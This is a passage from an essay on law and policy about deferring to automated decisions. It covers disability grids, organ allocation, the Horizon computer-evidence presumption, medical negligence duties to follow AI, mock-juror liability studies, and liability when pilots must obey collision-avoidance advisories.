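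That division is persuasive, and all nine justices accepted the table. But Campbell's case shows how a valid table can still lead to a bad decision. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work" and another that she could lift no more than ten pounds. The judge dismissed the second report and never asked her about lifting, although she said she could not lift things. She had no lawyer, and nobody told her that the case depended on whether she could do light work. Justice Brennan joined the ruling but criticised the hearing, and Justice Marshall would have sent the case back. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

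The grid removed one source of inconsistency and made the remaining human judgement more important, because a single wrong category now decided the claim. A claimant who knows the category can at least check the result against the published table, and could still do so if a computer had looked up the row.

### Ranking patients for donated organs

There are too few donated organs for every patient who needs one. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, a national body that works under federal law, writes the rules for who goes first and runs the computer system that applies them. Regional non-profit organisations recover the organs and offer them to hospitals.

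1. Hospitals enter medical data about their waiting patients, and the regional organisation enters data about the donor.
2. The computer removes patients who cannot use the organ, for example because of their blood type or size.
3. It ranks the others by a published formula for that organ. The resulting list is called a match run.
4. The regional organisation must offer the organ to patients in that order. A surgeon may decline on a patient's behalf, and the offer then passes to the next patient.

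The list therefore binds the people who distribute organs, but surgeons may still refuse an organ. A surgeon who refuses an organ for one patient normally may not give it to another patient further down the list.

The formula for lungs, in use since 2023, gives each patient up to 100 points. Up to 25 points reflect how soon the patient is likely to die without a transplant, and up to 25 reflect how long the patient is likely to live after one. Children and past living donors can earn up to 25 more. The remaining 25 cover biological obstacles to finding a match and the efficiency of transporting the organ.

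Suppose one patient earns 80 per cent of the points for urgency and 40 per cent of those for survival after the transplant, while another earns the reverse. Both get 30 points in total. If urgency counted twice as much as survival, as it did in the previous formula, the first patient would score much higher. Doctors can estimate urgency and survival, but no medical fact determines how much each should count.

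Congress asked for an "equitable" distribution of organs in 1984, and federal regulations add aims such as avoiding waste and limiting the effect of where a patient lives. The network's committees propose the weights, and the public can comment before the board adopts them. Patients can also challenge the formula itself. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in New York, sued because the rules offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local district. Within days, the network replaced the districts with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, which changed the order for everyone on the waiting list.

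Federal regulations allow an exception when an organ would otherwise go unused. A hospital may then transplant it into any medically suitable patient but must report the circumstances. The exception is sensible because organs deteriorate while hospitals consider them, and a kidney that dozens of surgeons have declined may become unusable before it has been offered for everyone on the list.

The regional organisations began to depart from the list far more often in the early 2020s. A New York Times investigation found in February 2025 that they had skipped patients in nearly 20 per cent of transplants from dead donors in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. Sometimes they made "open offers", which let a hospital choose any of its own patients. The organisations replied that they were saving organs that would otherwise have gone to waste.

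That defence is hard to confirm. The share of recovered kidneys that were never transplanted rose from about a fifth in 2019 to more than a quarter in 2023, while skipping became common. Donors were also changing, and new rules in 2021 sent kidneys over longer distances, so the waste might have been worse without the skipping. But the Times also found that organs given out of sequence went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates, a disparity that avoiding waste does not justify. The federal agency that supervises the network had told it in 2024 to bring the practice under control.

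An open offer helps a patient at the hospital that receives it, but the patients who were higher on the list seldom find out that they were passed over, so they can't complain. In this respect, overriding the list differs from overriding a cockpit warning. A better exception would give hard-to-place organs their own published ranking, with a fixed point at which staff switch to it, as the network has done for some livers.

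### The presumption that a computer was working

English courts have faced the opposite problem, computer evidence that people could hardly ever rebut. From 1984, a party in England and Wales who relied on a computer-produced statement had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the other side shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software worked.

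According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, that threshold is low in principle, and once the defence meets it, the prosecution must prove reliability to the criminal standard. But Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission went wrong by reasoning from simple breath-testing devices. A technician can check a breath tester against a sample of known strength. Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, linked thousands of branches, and no branch manager could test it that way.

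The Post Office treated shortfalls in Horizon's accounts as money that the sub-postmasters who ran its branches had lost or stolen. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of resulting prosecutions at more than 900, and Biles's *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* puts it at more than 700. The lower figure probably covers only the cases that the Post Office brought itself, since other authorities also prosecuted. Counting every prosecutor, between 900 and 1,000 people were convicted. Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions by statute in 2024.

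Defendants could not rebut the presumption because the Post Office, which had accused them, and Fujitsu held the evidence they needed, including the error logs, the lists of known faults and the records of remote changes to branch accounts. A sub-postmaster could see only that Horizon's figure did not match the cash. Computer Weekly reports the barrister Paul Marshall's point that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. It took a group lawsuit by 555 claimants to establish, in December 2019, that software errors could have created false shortfalls.

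A computer that is nearly always right may still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that 12,000 branches each draw up accounts every month and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. That produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes a real shortfall in one of every 5,000 accounts, there are about 29 real shortfalls a year, and a third of all reported shortfalls are false. The court needs to know how often a reported loss is real, which it cannot work out from an overall accuracy of 99.99 per cent alone.

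Not everyone blames the presumption for the miscarriages of justice. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a sub-postmaster. The UK government attributes the miscarriages to "deliberate failures" to interrogate and disclose evidence. The old requirement might not have helped much, since the House of Lords ruled in 1993 that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills, and the Post Office would surely have found someone to vouch for Horizon. The presumption probably did its harm indirectly. Prosecutors who did not have to prove that Horizon worked had little reason to collect records of its faults, and judges had less reason to insist on seeing them.

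### Slow reform

In 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). In early 2025 the government asked for evidence on it. It suggested that any reform cover only material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

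In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read from a minister's letter that gave examples of countries with stricter rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. But the minister preferred to change the rules of court, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

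The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The committee then approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its next published rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, list no change on computer evidence and keep the presumption that a computer was working.

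The committee's worry is reasonable, since routine prosecutions for driving offences depend on computers. Chakrabarti's amendment largely met it by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem of how a person can make a challenge without access to the system. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Beamish told the House the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. He said that when campaigners first exposed the program, the Post Office had told them it held no information about it.

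### Huq's case for a better machine

Article 22 of the GDPR partly gives people a right to a human decision, and Horizon might seem to prove that they need one. The law professor Aziz Huq argued against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Cary Coglianese, another law professor, summarises and supports Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review.

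Huq finds that each of the usual reasons for preferring a human decision-maker depends on circumstances. Human reasoning is also hard to inspect, and officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Machines often make fewer errors overall, though not in very unusual cases or where the decision is a choice between values. Being judged in a few minutes by a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than receiving a result from a computer. The next generation may find today's discomfort with machines puzzling.

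Huq therefore argues that if a program is flawed, the state owes people a better program, not a review by an unreliable human. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. Huq accepts that automation has practical and technical limits but sees no reason in principle to guarantee a human decision. Coglianese goes a little further and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better.

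Much of the support for this view comes from how badly officials perform. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) list human failings from fatigue to racial bias, and note how much disability decisions vary between officials. A 2011 analysis of one Social Security office found that the share of claims granted by its fifteen busiest judges ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Coglianese and Lai also cite research finding that machine learning could raise the number of water polluters inspectors identify by as much as 600 per cent. Correcting one program may also be easier than retraining thousands of staff.

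The figures on judges are damning, because differences between claimants can hardly explain so wide a range. The pollution example is less relevant, because an inspector can check the prediction by visiting the factory, whereas nobody can determine a claimant's legal entitlement by observation. If the pollution prediction is wrong, the consequence for the owner is an inspection.

Huq's remedy also helps future claimants more than it helps a claimant the program has already failed. Correcting the formula a year later would not have helped Campbell pay her rent in the meantime. She needed someone to ask how much she could lift, whether a person or a machine then applied the table.

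### Due process, explanation and empathy

American courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing what the person could lose, how much another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Coglianese expects automation to pass this test easily because it can reduce both errors and costs. That is plausible when the affected person can find the system's errors.

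In 2011 the Houston school district refused to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of low scores from a private company's secret formula, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. In 2017 a federal judge allowed a due process claim by Houston teachers to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for errors, and the parties later settled. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be costly and might change their colleagues' scores. With the disability grid, by contrast, a judge can correct one claimant's category without affecting anyone else.

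Huq is right that the law tolerates many unexplained human decisions, such as street stops. But people who lose a benefit or a job usually get reasons, and automated decisions about benefits and jobs should be compared with those cases. Coglianese argues that an official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm need only show that the thermometer is accurate, not explain how it works. This analogy has the same weakness as the Law Commission's reliance on breath testers, because anyone can check a thermometer against a second one. An explanation also tells people which fact to dispute. Campbell needed only to be told "the judge thinks you can lift 20 pounds", and no account of the grid's general accuracy could have replaced that.

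Coglianese concedes that an automated government could be accurate and fair and still leave people with nobody who listens, and so proposes a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Separating the two is a good idea, because a hurried official with the power to decide may be neither kind nor accurate. But a sympathetic employee who can change nothing may make a frightened claimant angrier. That employee should at least be able to correct a wrong fact and suspend the decision while someone checks it.

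### Errors that fall unequally

Huq's standard of a well-calibrated decision leaves an important choice open. A score is calibrated if it means the same for everyone, so that a rejection is as likely to be correct for one group as for another. Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimants | 500 | 200 |
| Ineligible claimants rejected | 300 | 120 |
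| Eligible claimants rejected | 200 | 80 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of eligible claimants rejected | 40% | 10% |

The program catches 60 per cent of ineligible claimants in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it rejects in each group are in fact ineligible. Yet an eligible person in group A is four times as likely to lose a benefit as one in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable for an imperfect program when the groups have different rates of ineligibility. Improving the program can shrink the gap, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Human officials face the same conflict, but it is harder to see because nobody tabulates their errors.

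Kidney transplants provide a real example of unequal error that partly supports Huq. A common estimate of kidney function used to include an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients started to accumulate waiting time later than they should have. The transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct the records. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had received extra waiting time, about two years on average. The shared formula had disadvantaged patients across the country, but because it was written down, the network could identify them and restore their lost waiting time. It would be very hard to do the same for patients whose illness thousands of doctors had individually underestimated.

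### Disclosure, challenge and the choice of goal

A train's protection system may brake without the driver first seeing its code, because engineers can test it against stopping distances and signals, the driver has no time to argue, and nobody disputes that trains should not collide. Any of these conditions may fail when an output binds an official or a court, so the law has to add protections that a braking rule does not need.

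Disclosure has to cover the formula, the data that the system used about the person, the software version, its known faults and its error rate in similar cases. Horizon shows why faults should be public, since one defendant's unexplained shortfall looked like an excuse until hundreds of similar cases suggested a defect. If a supplier withholds this material as a trade secret, the agency can still use the program for advice, but the program's output should not bind anyone.

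The person must then be able to use the material before losing the benefit or going to prison. They need to know which finding matters, get expert help when the system is complicated, and reach an official who can correct the data and rerun the calculation. A defendant who identifies a plausible fault, or shows that the other side is withholding the records needed to look for one, should not have to prove that the computer failed. Patients on a transplant list need an auditor to act for them, since they can't contest an omission they never hear about.

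The legislature should choose the goal. Coglianese and Lai argue that automation could make government more accountable because an algorithm works only if someone states its objective with mathematical precision. That is true, but a contractor may be the one who states it. American constitutional law would not prevent this, since courts have accepted legislative goals as vague as the "public interest", as Coglianese and Lai note. A statute that requires only accurate decisions would leave a programmer to choose between equally reliable rejections and equal treatment of eligible claimants.

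Legislators can decide which errors are worse and whether urgency should count for more than long-term benefit. They can also require the agency to publish its weights for comment before anyone has to obey the result. They need not vote on every weight, and patients waiting for lung transplants would suffer if each revision required an act of Congress.

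## Medical negligence and the duty to follow a more accurate machine

A duty to follow a machine can arise without a statute or a published formula. When an injured patient sues a doctor for negligence, the court compares what the doctor did with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation, a benchmark called the standard of care. This standard changes as tools improve, so a court could decide that a reasonable doctor would have accepted a program's diagnosis.

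A duty to follow a more accurate program is less direct than a pilot's duty to obey, because the doctor may still reject the program's answer and risks only a lawsuit. But doctors, hospitals and insurers try to predict what courts will do, so the threat of damages can change medical practice well before any court rules.

### How courts come to require a device

In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the storm warnings. Carrying radios was not a general custom in the coastal trade, and courts sometimes accepted the lack of a custom as a full defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal judge Learned Hand rejected that defence. A suitable radio was not expensive, and Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

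The radio only relayed a forecast, and the captain decided what to do. But its absence mattered only because a prudent captain who heard the forecast would have taken shelter. If a court requires people to have a device because of the information it provides, it will usually also expect them to act on that information, so a duty to have the device can become a duty to heed it.

Hand later put the test for negligence into a formula. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a program costs $10 per scan and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 scans, and each missed cancer does $200,000 of harm. The expected benefit is $100 per scan, so a clinic that refused to buy the program would be negligent by this test.

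American courts long asked only whether doctors had followed medical custom, but by 2009 almost half the states had adopted a standard of reasonable care instead, according to Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington found eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test that their profession did not consider necessary. Other courts did not follow that decision directly, but they have often treated a new technology as compulsory once doctors accepted it. In 1910 Washington's courts would not treat a failure to take an x-ray as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that such a failure could support a case, and by 1961 the requirement to x-ray injuries was clearly established.

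Courts can also favour the wrong device. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues recount that juries kept finding against doctors and hospitals still used the monitors in about 85 per cent of American births. A regulator that sets an evidence threshold can revise a rule when the evidence changes, but no one has that job in negligence law. A doctor who stops using a discredited device has to persuade a jury that other doctors are wrong to keep using it.

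### From better diagnosis to fewer doctors

Froomkin and Kerr are law professors and Pineau is a computer scientist. They assume that a program will one day diagnose some condition measurably better than doctors, making fewer errors of one kind (missed cases or false alarms) and no more of the other. From there they argue that malpractice law could end up harming patients:

1. Once the program is demonstrably better, a hospital that does not use it risks paying damages for every misdiagnosis. Adoption is easy because the program can run anywhere and needs only digital data from the hospital.
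2. At first, doctors check its results. This saves no money, so hospitals give each doctor more results to check, and the checks become cursory.
3. A doctor who overrules the program takes a large legal risk, because the program is right more often. Doctors stop overruling it, and hospitals stop paying them to look.
4. Students avoid the specialty, and few new experts replace those who leave.
5. Engineers build a sharper scanner. The program cannot read its images without retraining, and retraining needs thousands of images labelled by experts who are now scarce.
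6. If programs also choose the treatment, new records show only the results of their own choices. A program that always recommends a drug for some cancer will produce no evidence on whether radiation works better.

Errors may then go unnoticed for years, because a missed tumour can take that long to become apparent. Froomkin and colleagues say that nobody could be confident the program was staying good or would keep improving, though they do not say that it must get worse.

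Some evidence supports the early steps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a study of four Polish endoscopy centres published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found that after doctors started using AI, they became worse at colonoscopies without it. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, but the drop is large.

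The predicted flight from radiology has been much slower. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted about a decade ago that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and said medical schools should stop training them. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–18 was the highest since 2010.

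The fifth step also depends on experts being the only source of labels. In cancer screening, engineers can label the original scans using registry records of which women later developed a tumour. Froomkin and colleagues reply that this takes years and a lot of work. Their objection is fair for a new scanner, which needs labels at once, but it matters less for one that hospitals will use for a decade. The argument is most convincing about treatment, because no registry can record the results of a therapy that nobody received.

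### Requiring a doctor as well as the machine

Froomkin and colleagues want courts or legislatures to define the standard of care as requiring both the program and a doctor who takes a meaningful part in reviewing its diagnosis. A patient could then sue a hospital that left out either. A doctor would not be negligent merely for departing from the program's answer, but would have to show that the decision was appropriate, as in any other case.

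They prefer this to a rule excusing any override that is not grossly negligent, because that rule would make doctors too willing to overrule correct diagnoses. They also reject a general exemption for doctors who do not use the program, because it would leave patients with worse care.

The remedy would be expensive, as they admit, since hospitals would pay for both the program and the doctor. It could also make diagnoses less accurate. Over 10,000 diagnoses, a doctor with the record assumed in the earlier worked example would correct 60 of the program's errors and wrongly override it 495 times. Engineers could use only the 60 corrections as training data, and patients would suffer 435 more errors than if the program had decided alone.

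Doctors may do better than that as long as they and the programs make different mistakes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone. But as programs improve, doctors will have fewer of their errors to correct, so the remedy will produce less useful data just as the false overrides become harder to justify.

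Froomkin and colleagues also consider a cheaper option, a tax on diagnostic programs to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists who would audit the programs and label new data. The proposal deserves more weight than they give it. The experts could read a random sample of scans without seeing the program's answers, and a panel could investigate the disagreements. That would preserve expertise and expose errors without letting every doctor overrule a more accurate program.

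### Why a better average may not create a duty

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a program's greater statistical accuracy is not enough to oblige a doctor to use or follow it. Her argument concerns English law, which protects doctors more than the newer American standard does. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so English courts can also find that a whole profession has fallen behind, though they rarely do.

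Berz's main objection is that an average says too little about the case in hand. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor, and it may do badly with this patient. She cites research in which machine-learning models for hospital use failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A program can also improve the overall results while making them worse for a minority that its training data left out. In her view, a duty to follow a program's output requires four conditions:

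- **Lawful approval.** Regulators have cleared the program as a medical device.
- **Institutional endorsement.** A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended it.
- **Clinical applicability.** The patient falls within the group and purpose for which the program was designed.
- **Interpretability.** The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the program gave this answer.

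When all four conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the output should have to give a reason beyond unease. Following the output blindly can also be negligent, for example when other tests contradict it.

Taken alone, the objection about averages would also count against NICE's guidance on drugs, which is based on averages too, yet a doctor who ignores that guidance must give a reason. Negligence law also does not normally excuse people because they believe they are better than average. Most of the bail judges discussed earlier would have said this of themselves, and they were wrong. Applicability answers Berz's worry better, because it identifies the patients for whom the average is a poor guide.

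Interpretability is the hardest condition to defend. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show they work. Explanations also made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and Berz herself accepts that they can overwhelm doctors. Warning doctors that a patient differs from those in the training data would probably help more than explaining the program's reasoning.

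Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than it seems. Froomkin and colleagues assume the program has been shown to be better, while Berz explains who should have to show this and for which patients. Endorsement by an expert body would also give negligence law an evidence threshold that someone can revise, which it now lacks.

Whether a duty to follow the machine is reasonable also depends on what "following" requires. Berz gives the example of a test for breast cancer that catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Among 1,000 women without symptoms, about ten have cancer. The test flags nine of them and 89 healthy women, so only about 9 per cent of flagged women are ill. A duty to accept each flag as a diagnosis would be absurd. But if a missed cancer does $200,000 of harm, the expected harm of ignoring a flag is about $18,000, far more than the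 cost of another scan. A court could reasonably require the doctor to investigate the flag while leaving the doctor free to doubt it.

### What mock jurors penalise

Few courts have ruled on these questions, so researchers have asked potential jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

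Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the mean ratings, where a higher rating means less risk of liability.

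| Treatment given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Different | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Different | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever treatment the doctor gave, while standard treatment raised it by only 0.68. This result counts against a common view among lawyers, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the safest legal use of AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. Doctors who kept to the standard dose against the AI's advice got no protection from doing so.

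The second experiment found the same pattern among Americans, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points. The two studies recruited and excluded people differently, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in public opinion. German adults gave less weight to the AI's advice than to standard treatment. Jurors' deference to AI therefore seems real but modest, and it varies between countries.

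Radiology experiments have found larger effects. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), writing in *NEJM AI*, gave 1,334 American adults a story in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had detected the bleed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. Bernstein warned, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that contradicting a correct AI could be worse for a radiologist than making the same mistake without AI.

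Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it flagged a scan, or when it cleared one. 2 Minute Medicine reports that this made them less likely to side with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to about a third. Jurors can use the error rate for flagged scans to judge roughly how much a radiologist should have trusted a flag, so courts should want to hear that rate whenever a patient's lawyer relies on a flag.

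The way a radiologist uses the AI also matters. A study in *Nature Health* in March 2026, by a team that included Bernstein, described a patient whose brain scan an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, describes two versions of the case, of which each participant read one. The radiologist either looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or looked first without the AI and then again with it. About 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53 per cent after two. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* also gives the 53 per cent figure.

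The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were probably rewarding visible care. An independent first reading may also protect against automation bias, but it takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. The researchers do not know whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

None of these experiments includes the expert witnesses or jury deliberation of a real trial, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But the experiments do reproduce an important bias in who sues. Patients may sue when a doctor wrongly overrules the AI, but they have no injury to sue over when the doctor was right to overrule it, so courts hardly ever see correct overrides. In Radiology Business, Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the *Nature Health* study, warned that radiologists are under pressure to go along with the AI because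 anyone who wrongly departs from it can expect to have that held against them.

That pressure would be useful if the program were much better than the doctor and the doctor could not tell when it was wrong. But the jurors in the chemotherapy experiments had no evidence of how good the program was. They knew only that it had regulatory approval and that the hospital used it routinely, and they still penalised doctors for rejecting it.

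### AI with a doctor, and AI over a doctor

The best trial of AI in cancer screening shows why the distinction matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores.

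| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and earlier results from the trial showed that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The gain in detection is impressive, but most of it came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. A fall in cancers between screenings is better evidence that screening caught dangerous tumours earlier, but that fall was 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

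Even so, the trial is good evidence for a duty to use AI. A screening programme that kept two readers and refused the software would be in much the same position as the tug owners without a radio, at least once the software was affordable and widely available.

The trial is not evidence for a duty to obey the AI. Radiologists decided which women to recall in both groups, and nobody tested letting the AI overrule them when they disagreed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, came closer to testing this. Its software alerted radiologists when they passed a scan it had classified as suspicious, and they could reject the alert. The researchers do not yet know how often the rejections were right, but plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up. That rate will matter more to a court considering a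 duty to defer than any comparison of overall accuracy.

### Laws that keep the doctor and laws that remove one

Some American states have reserved medical decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision. Insurers may still use AI in the process. This is a one-way rule of the kind described earlier, because it guards against wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025, prohibiting therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own and requiring a licensed professional to review any treatment plan that AI produced.

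Such laws do not protect a doctor from negligence claims. Even where a statute lets only a doctor decide, a jury may penalise the doctor for disagreeing with the program. This gives the doctor a strong incentive to follow the program. A legislature that wants independent judgement would also have to tell courts how to treat a doctor's reasonable disagreement with the program.

Other authorities have let machines act alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to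 the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

A doctor must approve every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. Authority passes to the machine in steps, as it did on Washington's Metro.

The samples are small. If no serious error occurred in 100 patients, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. With 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6 per cent. That much evidence is tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but would be far too weak for drugs that can kill. The first stage will also produce few disagreements to study. If the doctor rejected one prescription in twenty, Utah would have five cases from which to judge whether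 the doctor or the AI was right.

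## Who is liable when the machine had to be obeyed

A court can fairly ask why a doctor accepted a program's wrong answer, because the doctor was free to reject it. A pilot who was legally required to obey a machine had no such choice and should not be blamed when the machine was wrong. But if the law only excuses the pilot, injured passengers bear the losses from the machine's mistakes. They still need compensation, and whoever can improve the machine needs a reason to do it.

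### Where the loss falls

The machine can be right or wrong, and the person can obey or override it. The table gives the usual position in transport.

| | Person at the controls | Employer | Manufacturer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, machine right | Nothing | Injuries and delay from the manoeuvre | Nothing | Nothing |
| Obeyed, machine wrong | Usually nothing | Passengers' claims, often without fault | Claims for a defect | Seldom pays |
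| Overridden, machine right | Discipline or prosecution | Claims for the employee's mistake | A share if its instructions were unclear | A share if its own controllers contributed |
| Overridden, machine wrong | Perhaps an inquiry | Delay | Nothing | Nothing |

Obeying a correct instruction can still hurt someone, for example when a sudden climb throws an unbelted passenger against the ceiling. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline pay for such injuries without proof of fault, up to a little over $200,000 per passenger. The airline can avoid paying more than that by proving it was not negligent. It is sensible for the airline to bear this loss, because it can insure against it and spread the cost over every ticket.

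If the instruction was wrong, passengers have the same claim against the airline and can also sue the manufacturer. They can rarely sue the state, even though it imposed the duty to obey and approved the equipment. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court barred claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft, because Congress has kept the government immune from suits over such policy choices.

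When a person correctly overrides a machine, this usually prevents the accident, so nobody sues and the manufacturer pays nothing for the fault. Liability therefore gives the manufacturer no reason to fix it. Requiring people to report overrides can reveal such faults, provided that people who report do not risk punishment for disobeying the machine.

### Separation during an RA

Controllers are normally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. *Follow the RA!* (Tremaud, 2003), an Airbus conference paper, quotes the ICAO procedure for when an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with a resolution advisory (RA). The controller is then no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges a report that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or when the crew acknowledges a new clearance.

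The rule is fair to controllers, who must leave such an aircraft alone, but it does not assign their responsibility to anyone else. The pilot keeps final authority over the aircraft but cannot see all the traffic around it. If something goes wrong in those seconds, victims will mostly sue the airline or the equipment maker.

The suspension does not excuse earlier mistakes. A controller who let two aircraft converge may still be liable for that, and so may an employer who left the controller to work alone.

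### Prosecutions and claims after Überlingen

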